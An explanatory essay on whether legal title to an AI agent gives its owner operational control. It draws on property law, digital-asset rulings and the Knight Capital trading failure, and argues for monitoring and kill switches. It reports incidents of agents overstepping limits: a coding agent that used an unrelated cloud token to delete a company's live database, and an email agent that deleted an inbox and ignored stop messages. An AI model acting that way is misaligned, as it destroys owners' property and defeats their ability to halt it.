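# Whether Legal Ownership of an AI System Gives the Owner Operational Control

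## The parts of an AI system and the people who hold them

Legal ownership of an AI system determines what other people may do with it and whose permission they need. Control is the practical ability to stop the system, or make it do something different, when it goes wrong. The owner of a lorry usually has the keys, so nobody needs to think about the difference. With an AI system the difference takes some thought, mostly because the system's parts belong to different parties and sit in different places.

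Suppose a distributor of kitchen equipment owns an AI purchasing agent, a system that watches the stock, compares suppliers' prices, places orders and pays for them with little step-by-step human direction. A contractor wrote it, and the contract gave the distributor all rights in the software. At two in the morning, the agent begins ordering the same pallet of steel pans every few minutes. The night supervisor notices the confirmations piling up in a shared inbox and wants to stop the agent. The company clearly has the right to stop its own software, but the supervisor needs a password, a phone number or a plug to do it, and it isn't obvious which.

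### Who holds what

An agent like this involves several parties. The developer trains the model, the part that reads the stock figures and works out what to order. The host runs the machines. The deployer, here the distributor, puts the system to work for some purpose. The user, such as a buyer in the purchasing department, gives it tasks. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and the law of agency, uses "developer" for whoever adds prompts and tools to a model, and "trainer" for the party that trains the model. One company can fill more than one role. The distributor rents its model from a vendor that both trains and hosts it, and rents ordinary cloud computers from a second company to run the program that drives the model.

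The table shows the usual position for such an arrangement. Title is the legal term for ownership. Possession means having physical or technical hold of a thing, whether or not one has title to it.

| Part | Who has title | Who has possession | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) | The model vendor | The model vendor | The model vendor |
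| Running copies of the model | The model vendor | The model vendor | The model vendor |
| The program around the model | The distributor | The cloud company, and any staff with a login | Staff with the right login; the cloud company |
| The machines | The vendor and the cloud company | The same two companies | The same two; the distributor can shut down the computers it rents |
| Access credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) | The distributor, for what title to a password is worth | Anyone with a copy | The service that issued them; the distributor's administrator |
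| Accounts with suppliers | The distributor, within the supplier's terms | The supplier | The supplier; the distributor's administrator |
| Money | The distributor | The bank | The bank or card issuer; staff with authority over the account |

Few deployers own or control the model they use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and apart from those three companies only Chinese developers ran their own models. Renting a model gives the customer very few property rights. ConductAtlas, a website that keeps records of companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's business terms as giving the customer "only a limited right to use the Services". OpenAI's services agreement does, however, assign all output to the customer. A distributor that ordered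 pans through a model on those terms would therefore own the text of its orders but have no property rights in the model that wrote them.

A file of weights does nothing until a machine loads it and makes a running copy. A large vendor keeps many copies running, and the same copy may answer many customers within a minute, so the distributor has no copy of its own to switch off. The vendor can refuse the distributor's requests, and may do so even if the distributor hasn't asked it to. Anthropic's terms, in another record at ConductAtlas, let the company suspend a customer's access when, for example, it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services.

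The supervisor has the best chance of stopping the system at the program around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. This program runs a loop that sends the model the stock figures, reads the reply and carries out any order it contains. If the loop stops, the model receives nothing more to answer. But many companies rent this part too. A business that uses HubSpot's Breeze agents fills in templates on HubSpot's platform, which runs on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither the platform nor the business fully controls. A loop can also start other loops. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that ordinary commercial tools for programmers now launch teams of sub-agents from a single instruction. Stopping the first program may not stop the others, so the supervisor would also need to check them.

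An AI agent's credentials determine how much damage it can do. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a staging environment, where programmers test changes away from live data. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a token that gave access to PocketOS's account with its cloud provider. With that token it deleted the volume where PocketOS kept its live database. PocketOS's undisputed ownership of the data did not prevent the deletion.

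The distributor has accounts on its suppliers' platforms, but it is not settled whether an account holder may have an agent operate one. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls this the delegation gap, because the account holder clearly has rights but existing law does not directly address whether software may exercise them for her. Amazon has threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, because it did not identify itself as an agent.

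Payment firms are building checks of their own. *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* (Umoh, October 2026) reports the view of Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, that the firm must know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, so that a person can still refuse. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each participant saw, for use in a dispute. The headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls it "no help when it buys something you didn't approve". The records will be useful to the distributor in the morning, but freezing the company card would help limit the spending at two o'clock, although the agent could still order from a supplier that gives thirty days' credit.

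### What the law means by ownership, and what control is

The agent itself owns nothing in the table. Mukherjee and Chang write that under current law an AI system is property, has no rights or duties, and cannot be sued. American courts have upheld this when it has been tested. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that an inventor under the Patent Act must be a natural person. A company that rents a model does not own it and instead receives a service under contract. Calling a system an "agent" changes none of this. Engineers use the word for a system that can plan and act without step-by-step control, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that their definition does not require a legal person. The same work cites the economist Andrew Koh and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield for two ways of making someone answerable. One ties each agent to a legally responsible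 human. The other would make the agent a legal person with its own assets, from which a winning plaintiff could collect.

Legal ownership is the set of rights over a thing that the law lets someone enforce against other people. Which rights belong in the set is a matter for property theory. For the distributor, they would include a claim against the contractor if the contractor sold the purchasing program to a rival. Each of these rights works through people, who either comply or are made to by a court. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, instead defines an agent's owner as whoever keeps it running and has the power to shut it down. That definition makes control part of ownership, so it leaves unanswered whether legal title brings control. Dias Ferreira also draws a useful distinction between the power to shut an agent down and the authority to say what it may do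 on one's behalf, and observes that a vendor can have the power while its customer has the authority. That authority is close to what lawyers call a right to control, which is a legal entitlement to give instructions, whether or not anyone can make them effective.

Operational control is the practical ability to see what a system is doing, halt it, change what it does and keep others from running it, all in time to limit harm. The time available depends on how fast the harm builds up. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between ownership and control for the data centres and networks that AI runs on. It says that an operator that owns all of its infrastructure may still lack "operational sovereignty" if it relies on outside providers to monitor the equipment or carry out its commands.

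The definition includes four abilities (observing, halting, redirecting and excluding others), and a person can easily have one without the rest. Observing comes first in practice because people don't stop an action they haven't noticed. The distributor's supervisor was lucky with that inbox. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 showed a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they hit a limit.

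The same survey found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. These figures come from public information, not experiments, so a product may have an undocumented stop button or a documented one that works badly. Some business platforms only allowed stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. On such a platform, the distributor might have to shut down the agent that schedules deliveries to stop the one buying pans.

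Customers often don't know how much control they have over an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields, and 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Another 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, but the poll did not test this. One in five did not know who in their organisation would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

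Redirecting a system means changing what it does while it runs, and an incident from February 2026 shows how that can fail. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the agent began deleting her inbox in bulk and that messages from her phone ordering it to stop had no effect. Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". According to her explanation in the AI Incident Database entry, the instruction was lost when the software compacted its context, shortening its working record of the conversation to save space. Yue had every right to instruct the agent, but she stopped it through her possession of the computer it ran on.

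A user's instructions can also be overridden by design. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that prompts from the company that built the product take priority, for safety and security.

People tend to forget that control includes the ability to exclude others. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, reported on X that a quick search had turned up hundreds of OpenClaw installations with their administrative page open to the internet. Anyone who found such a page could read every credential the agent used and alter what its operator saw. The people who had set up those installations may have had title, possession and a working off switch, but they were sharing control with any stranger who came across the address.

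### Two answers

One view is that the distributor's ownership is only a claim on paper once the system acts by itself, because the software runs the same way whoever holds title. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of who owned it were lost, it would go on exactly as before. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the cases of an owner who dies while the agent keeps operating and an "escaped" system that acts beyond its owner's control. Even an owner who is alive and paying attention may lack control, because title provides at most the authority to stop a harmful action. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that oversight is meaningful only when the responsible party also has the information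 and time to stop the action before it does harm.

The other answer is that owners normally do control their systems, and that the law can keep it that way. A buyer can choose a product with a stop button, guard the passwords and insist on a phone number that is answered at night. Most of the agents in the 2025 index had a documented way to stop them, and Yue did stop hers. The law can also give owners a reason to stay in control. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors and expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions and granted the authority. A distributor that must pay for the pans whatever its software did has a reason to give the night supervisor a password. Despite the worry about the ownerless newsletter, Fagan largely takes this side, and concludes that the standard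 rules of property can assign an owner even to software that nobody can trace.

The incidents so far don't fit the first answer very well. At PocketOS, a powerful token was stored where the agent could read it. Yue could control the software remotely only by chat message, which it could ignore. Both are setup faults that an owner can fix, and autonomy alone doesn't explain them. But the second answer depends on owners who, like Yue, have the machine in the next room. The distributor would need help from a model vendor, a cloud company, its suppliers and a bank, and has only its contracts with them to rely on. In the hardest case, where code sits on a cloud provider's servers and nobody can trace its owner, Fagan would generally give title to the first party that gains decrypted access to the code and takes custody of it, so ownership would go to whoever already has control.

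## What legal title gives an owner and what it does not

Fagan's rule for untraceable code bases title on control. The distributor's night supervisor is relying on the reverse inference, that the company must be able to stop the purchasing agent because it owns the agent. Lawyers have long argued about both inferences, using examples such as foxes, a sea lion and, more recently, bitcoin.

### Rights against people

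The usual starting point is the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), which divides legal relations into four pairs. If one person has a right, another has a duty. If one has a privilege, meaning a freedom to do something, the other has no right to have them refrain. If one has a power to change the other's legal position, the other has a liability to have it changed. If one has an immunity from such a change, the other is unable to make it, which Hohfeld called a disability. The distributor has a right, a privilege, a power and an immunity. The contractor has a duty not to sell the purchasing program to a rival, and no right to object when the distributor runs it. The distributor has the power to sell the program, and the contractor can't transfer ownership of it without the distributor's consent.

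Each of Hohfeld's paired legal relations, such as a right and its matching duty, is between persons. Lawyers call a right that holds against people generally a right *in rem*, Latin for "in a thing", which can be misread as a right against the thing itself. Hohfeld rejects that reading in a heading of *Fundamental legal conceptions as applied in judicial reasoning*, where he writes that such a right "is not a right 'against a thing'". The distributor has no rights against its purchasing program, because a program can't owe anyone a duty.

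Hohfeld's scheme does not specify which of these relations make up ownership. The best-known answer is from the Oxford lawyer Tony Honoré. His essay "Ownership" (1961) lists eleven "incidents", the ordinary features of owning something in a developed legal system. The last column, which is not Honoré's, sorts them by what the owner needs to benefit from each or, for the duty, to carry it out.

| Incident | What it amounts to | What it depends on |
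|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Getting the thing back from others and keeping them off it | Other people's conduct |
| Right to use | Using it oneself | Hold of the thing |
| Right to manage | Deciding who uses it and how | Other people's conduct for permissions; hold of the thing to carry a decision out |
| Right to the income | Collecting rent or fees | Other people's conduct |
| Right to the capital | Selling it, using it up or destroying it | Other people's conduct for a sale; hold of the thing to destroy it |
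| Right to security | Keeping it unless the law allows someone to take it | Other people's conduct |
| Transmissibility | Leaving it to one's heirs | Other people's conduct |
| Absence of term | Owning it with no expiry date | Other people's conduct |
| Duty to prevent harm | Not using it to harm others, or letting anyone else do so | Hold of the thing |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can take it for a debt | Other people's conduct |
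| Residuary character | Getting back what a lease or licence covered when it ends | Other people's conduct |

Most of the rights and duties on the list govern the owner's relations with other people. A few require control of the system itself, and these are the ones that matter when a supervisor wants to change what the agent is doing or shut it down. The duty to prevent harm is a difficult case, because the law can impose it on an owner who has lost the means to fulfill it.

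*'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'* combines the two writers' accounts and argues that the "bundle of rights" is a mixture of rights, privileges, powers and immunities. On that reading, an owner's freedom to destroy a thing is mostly a privilege, which means that nobody has a legal claim against the distributor for switching off its agent. But a privilege does not include the ability to exercise it, so the distributor may be legally free to switch off the agent and still have no means of doing so.

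### The argument in four premises

To get from ownership to control, one needs something like this:

1. Title reaches the running copy.
2. Someone is able to stop it.
3. The owner is that person, or can make that person act.
4. The stop comes before the harm.

If all four are true, the owner can get the system stopped in time. But they depend on different kinds of facts, and a contract of sale establishes only some of them.

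The first premise is a legal one, and it requires that the person own the thing that is running. The purchasing agent's owner owns the program but only rents the model. Even owning the program is complicated, because English law does not usually treat a computer file as something a person can own in the way they own a lorry. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, concluded in *Digital assets* (2023) that files are not, in general, objects of personal property rights. Twenty of the 35 people and organisations that responded on the point agreed. The Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London replied that passwords and access controls already let a person shut others out of a file, and the Commission accepted that someone might design a file that qualified. The owner of a program usually holds copyright instead, which restricts copying.

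A person can stop a system without meeting the first premise. For example, a cleaner who accidentally unplugs the machine stops it without owning it. The argument includes the premise because it is meant to show that the owner has control because of ownership.

The second premise is technical and requires a working switch, command or plug and a person who can reach it. The third is true if the owner can operate the switch directly, in which case title contributes little, or if the owner can compel someone else who can. The fourth depends on how quickly the harm builds up, which the supervisor cannot learn from property law or the contract.

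The third premise fails when a car is stolen. The owner still has title and the brakes work, but the thief is driving. A court could order the thief to return the car if anyone knew who the thief was, but by the time someone identifies the thief, the fourth premise has probably failed too.

A dog that ignores its owner is a different case, because nobody has taken the dog. It is off the lead and heading for a flock of sheep while the owner shouts. If it won't obey anyone and nobody can catch it, the second premise fails, and there is no thief to sue. If the owner can run fast enough to grab its collar, the second and third premises hold, but the owner still has to get there before the dog reaches the sheep. Summer Yue was in roughly this position when she ran for the Mac mini.

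### What a court can order

Legal title helps an owner mainly in making somebody else act. For ordinary goods, a court has three main remedies. It can order the person who has the thing to return it (which American lawyers call replevin), award damages, or grant an injunction ordering someone to do something or stop doing it. Damages come after the harm and stop nothing by themselves, though the prospect of paying them may make people careful. The other two remedies can stop a system if the person who receives the order has the system and complies.

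English courts protect goods largely through a claim called conversion. Anyone who deals with a thing in a way that is inconsistent with the owner's rights is liable for the loss, even if they acted innocently. Mr Justice Cotter's March 2026 High Court judgment in *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* shows how much of this protection carries over to things made of data. The case concerned a man who everyone agreed was the lawful owner of 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million, but who could not move any of it.

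Yuen kept the private key, the secret number that authorises transfers, on an offline device behind a PIN. But anyone who knew the device's 24-word "seed phrase" could rebuild the wallet on another device. In August 2023 someone transferred the coins without Yuen's consent. They ended up at 71 addresses on the blockchain and had not moved since that December. Yuen alleges that his estranged wife got the phrase by secretly recording him. She denies involvement, and the case had not gone to trial. Cotter nevertheless thought Yuen had a very high probability of success.

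Cotter struck out the conversion claim because the House of Lords had confined conversion to tangible things in *OBG v Allan* (2007), and a High Court judge has to follow that decision. Yuen kept his claims for a declaration of ownership and a proprietary injunction, and Cotter left room for judges to develop a new claim resembling conversion. Cotter said that if the wife had taken the coins, leaving Yuen unable to recover either them or their value would offend the common understanding of property. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) lists proprietary restitution, unjust enrichment and breach of confidence as the main routes still available to owners in this position.

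A declaration that Yuen owns the coins won't move them, because the Bitcoin software requires a valid signature, which a judgment doesn't provide. In November 2025 another judge had ordered the wife to disclose any PINs, passphrases and recovery seeds that would give access to the coins. She answered, in essentially one sentence, that she was unaware of any information she had to provide. The court can put pressure on her if that is false, but if it is true, Yuen needs to sue someone else.

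Judges enforce their orders with fines or prison for contempt of court. A program has no money and cannot be imprisoned, so an order against a runaway system has to name a person or company able to carry it out. American courts use civil contempt to make people obey, not to punish them for having disobeyed, so there would be no point in jailing an engineer who had lost the password needed to comply. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted that a defendant may plead a present inability to comply, but the defendant has to produce evidence of it.

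This matters less for the distributor than it might seem, because the model vendor and the cloud company both have staff who could cut the agent off in minutes, and both would presumably obey a judge. The distributor's problem is getting a court order in time to stop the next pallet of pans.

### When control makes someone an owner

Some rules of property law also support Fagan's view. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. The court held for Pierson because pursuit alone doesn't make a hunter the owner of a wild animal. The hunter must take the animal, or wound or trap it so that it can't escape. The dissenting judge would have protected a hunter with a reasonable prospect of a catch. The majority wanted a rule that people could apply without quarrelling, and possession is easier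 to establish than the prospect of a catch.

If capturing an animal creates title, its escape might end that title, and courts have ruled both ways. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), also from New York, an untrained sea lion brought from the Pacific coast escaped, and someone caught it off New Jersey. The owner sued and lost because the sea lion had regained its natural liberty and showed no sign of intending to return, so it belonged to whoever caught it next. In *Stephens v. Albers* (1927), the Supreme Court of Colorado refused to apply that rule to a silver fox that had escaped from a fur farm and been shot. The fox had a tattoo, fox farming was an established business, and anyone in the fur trade had reason to suspect that such a pelt had an owner.

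Neither the sea lion's owner nor the fox's owner could have called the animal back. The fox's owner did better because the tattoo and the trade were evidence of title, which had nothing to do with control. By analogy, software that carries its owner's name looks more like the fox than the sea lion. But the fox owner's title in Colorado secured a claim to the pelt without giving him any control over the live animal.

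Nobody can put a bitcoin in a cage, so for digital assets lawyers have had to say what takes the place of possession. Their answer is "control", and they have written tests for it. In the United States the test is in Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt. The New York State Senate publishes that state's version as *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*. A person has control if the record, or the system that holds it, gives them:

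- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record;
- the exclusive power to prevent others from enjoying substantially all of that benefit;
- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else; and
- a ready way to identify themselves as the person with those powers, such as a cryptographic key.

UNIDROIT's *Master Copy Principles plus Comments with Questions* (2022), a draft from the intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law, lists nearly the same three powers. UNIDROIT's Governing Council adopted the finished principles in May 2023, according to *The emergence of principles and best practices on digital assets*. The Law Commission described control more loosely for England and Wales, as the ability to exclude others from a thing, use it, and identify oneself as able to do both. It advised against defining control in statute because the technology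 varies too much and keeps changing.

Under both Article 12 and the UNIDROIT principles, a lender who secures a loan by taking control of the asset in this sense ranks ahead of one who used another method. The Law Commission went further and concluded that control gives even a thief some kind of title, which is good against everyone except the person the thief took the asset from. A few respondents objected, but the conclusion matches how the common law treats possession of goods, and it stops a second thief from defending a claim by pointing out that the first was also a thief.

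These tests are a poor guide to operational control because they were written for assets that mostly do nothing by themselves. There was no need to ask whether the holder of a bitcoin could see what it was doing or halt it. Under the New York text, a power can count as exclusive even if the system has a built-in protocol that will take control away. A person can also have control through someone else who acknowledges holding the record for them, and who owes them no duty unless an agreement or another law creates one. A customer could therefore have "control" of an asset while being unable to reach the custodian.

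One part of the New York test fits rented AI rather well. Under it, a power isn't exclusive if the holder can use it only when a second person joins in, but the second person can use it alone. The distributor can run its agent only while the model vendor cooperates, and the vendor can cut the agent off without asking the distributor.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and technical experts, distinguishes knowing a password from controlling an asset in its *Report on Control of Digital Assets* (March 2026). DLA Piper summarises the distinction with a bank account. Someone who knows the account's password does not really control the money, because the account is a debt the bank owes, and deleting the ledger entry does not cancel the debt. Someone with a private key, however, can move a digital asset whatever a court decides. Most of the credentials the supervisor can reach are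 like the bank password, because they work only while the company that issued them accepts them. The report is meant to help courts identify owners, so it treats control as evidence of title. But Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) notes that some privacy systems can hide who the controller is, which limits what anyone can prove without that person's help.

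Parliament has settled very little about what legal title to an AI system gives its owner. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force in England and Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025, has one operative section. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things one can possess, and rights one can enforce in court, such as debts. Under the Act, a thing can be property even though it is neither. The Act does not list qualifying assets, define control or create a remedy, and the Law Commission explained in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that the courts will decide the boundaries of the new category and the rights that go with it. Yuen's barrister argued that the Act gave judges a safe foundation for extending the tort of conversion to bitcoin, but Cotter did not accept this. The Act does not settle whether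 model weights could fall into the new category.

### Whether an owner without control is an owner

One might object that if the distributor can't stop the agent, and Yuen can't move the bitcoin, then perhaps they don't own these things in any meaningful sense. The objection has respectable support. Honoré treated the right to possess as the foundation of the other rights of ownership, and the Law Commission begins its chapter on control by calling the factual ability to exclude others, or let them in, "fundamental to the law of personal property". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* points out that philosophers disagree about which entitlements are essential to property, so a definition won't settle the question.

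Honoré based ownership on a *right* to be in control, and a person whose car is in a thief's garage still has that right and relies on it when suing to get the car back. He also did not think that an owner had to have every incident of ownership. If ownership ended whenever control did, every successful theft would make the thief the owner, and Yuen would have had no claim to bring to court. Of the 33 people who answered the Law Commission's question about whether title to a digital object can be separate from control of it, 24 agreed that it can and two disagreed.

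The objection is stronger when nobody has control. The owner of a stolen car can look for the thief, but there is nobody to look for when someone sends tokens to an address whose key nobody knows. The law firm Linklaters suggested to the Law Commission that the right conclusion may be that no person controls such tokens. In *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court similarly held that smart contracts nobody could alter or withdraw were not property. Title to such things could still pass in a will, but most of the rights in Honoré's list could not be enforced against anyone. It seems reasonable to say that ownership can survive without the owner's control as long as someone could control the thing, and becomes doubtful when nobody could.

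Dias Ferreira's definition of ownership includes control, so adopting it would remove the doubt. But the distributor could then no longer prove that it owned the purchasing agent by producing the contract, and would have to try switching the agent off instead.

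## Stopping a system in time, and the case of runaway trading software

Suppose the kitchen-equipment distributor owned the whole purchasing agent, including the model, and ran it on machines in its own basement, and the night supervisor knew every password. The first three premises would then hold, because the company would have title to the running copy and employ someone who could stop it. Title would not help establish the fourth premise, that the stop comes before the harm. That depends on how many minutes pass before the stop and how much harm the agent does in each.

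### Harm and delay

A simple formula separates the quantities that matter:

harm before the stop = harm rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

The time to detect runs from the first wrong action until a person notices it or an automatic check flags it. The time to decide runs from detection until someone with authority chooses to stop the system. The time to act runs from that decision until the system has stopped.

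Suppose the agent buys an unwanted £1,000 pallet of pans every five minutes, or £12,000 an hour. The supervisor notices after 30 minutes, spends 10 minutes on the phone to a manager who is reluctant to halt the company's purchasing, and then takes 50 minutes to find the right password. By then the agent has run for 90 minutes and spent £18,000. An alarm that cut the first delay to one minute would save £5,800. Keeping the password in the desk drawer might cut the last delay to two minutes and save £9,600, though the company's auditors might object to the security risk.

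The formula works only if harm builds up steadily, and often it doesn't. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with one command, so there was no meaningful rate of harm, and only a check before the command could have helped. Harm can also accelerate. If an agent launches copies of itself and their number doubles every ten minutes, they do about as much damage in the last ten minutes before the stop as in all the time before. Or harm can stop on its own, as when the company card reaches its limit.

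Harm can also continue after the system has stopped. The pallets already on order will still arrive, and somebody has to send them back. The formula also treats the rate of harm and the delays as independent, but people trying to fix a system they don't yet understand can make it do harm faster. Both happened to a brokerage firm in New Jersey in 2012.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the detailed record of what went wrong there. It is the order that settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

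The trouble was in Knight's order router, a program called SMARS. It took a customer's order, which Knight called a parent order, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

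In the summer of 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or setting, that had switched the old code on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

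The programme opened on Wednesday 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, some early orders went through the router, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that type. The first arrived about 89 minutes before the open, and the malfunction itself would last about half that long.

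When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending child orders for each customer order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

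Senior staff noticed a problem when the market opened, because large positions were building up in an internal account called the 33 Account. Finding the cause took much longer. The account collected positions from several sources, and nobody could quickly tell where these had come from. The firm's main monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits for each account, so anyone watching had to know them already.

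Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customer orders that reached those servers then triggered Power Peg there as well.

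Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 80 of those stocks, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion in shares that it didn't have and would need to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

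Knight met the first three premises about as well as any company could, and failed only to stop its system soon enough. It was running its own system on its own servers, and its staff were at work and watching. Nobody had stolen the router, and Knight could have physically disconnected it at any point.

### What a five-minute stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

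The true rate was probably lower at first, because Power Peg was initially running on one server and could run on all eight after the attempted repair. The SEC doesn't give the time of the repair. But if it came halfway through, and if each server caused losses at the same rate, the first five minutes would account for only about $11 million of the loss.

The other complication is that the $460 million includes whatever Knight lost after the router stopped, while it sold the shares it had bought and bought back the ones it had sold. If the router had traded at its average pace and been stopped after five minutes, Knight would still have had roughly $390 million of unwanted stock and $350 million of short positions. Smaller positions usually cost less per share to close, because trading less moves the price less. Both corrections increase the estimated saving, so at least $400 million seems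 safe.

Even if someone had noticed the problem and disconnected the router within a minute, Knight would have lost about $10 million at the average rate. Knight had given the 33 Account a limit of $2 million, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The account's net positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed that limit in roughly one second, which is enough time for an automatic check to act but not for a person.

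The SEC's findings partly support the objection that Knight was careless and that its case therefore shows little about what a competent owner can do. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole incident. Knight also knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. It had been warned in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review the others.

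I don't think the objection rescues the inference from ownership to control, though.

As the owner, Knight was free to install checks beforehand and had a strong financial reason to do so. Those checks would have given it control of the software, which legal title alone did not.

### What the law requires of trading firms

The law already required Knight to have such checks. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule covers brokers with a direct connection to an exchange or similar venue. Their systems must be reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if it looks erroneous or duplicated.

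Paragraph (d) of the rule, reproduced in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, puts these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", though the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) mentions limited exceptions. The requirement matters most when the broker and the owner of the trading software are different firms, as when a hedge fund's own program sends orders through a broker's connection. Before the rule, some brokers let customers' orders through unchecked, which was known as "naked" access. *Market Access*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulatory body, explains that the rule has effectively prohibited this. The broker must therefore be able to block orders from a program that the hedge fund owns.

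FINRA also asks highly automated firms what controls they use on misbehaving algorithms, "such as kill switches". A firm that buys its risk checks from a vendor must consider how it keeps direct and exclusive control of the limits. The distributor could usefully ask the same question about the spending limits on its rented agent.

Knight had a legal duty to have control of its systems, but neither that duty nor ownership gave it control. Its compliance department reviewed the systems in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review was largely an inventory of the checks Knight already had and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification, which, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

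The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to study the order because the SEC had published no formal guidance. It lists among Knight's failings the lack of controls to halt a system in response to the system's own aberrant behaviour. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. Knight stood to lose far more from a runaway router than any regulator was likely to fine it, yet it had not built those controls, which counts against the view that liability will make owners stay in control.

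Article 12 of the European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which the UK has kept in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires investment firms to have a kill switch, or "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to, including clients' orders. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This ability would have helped with the 33 Account, where Knight's staff could see the positions but not their source. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes an effective switch as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

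Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, which limits how much it could have helped Knight. Cancelling them would not have reversed the 4 million trades the router had already made. Cancelling orders also does not stop a program from sending new ones, so a firm in Knight's position would have to disconnect the router as well.

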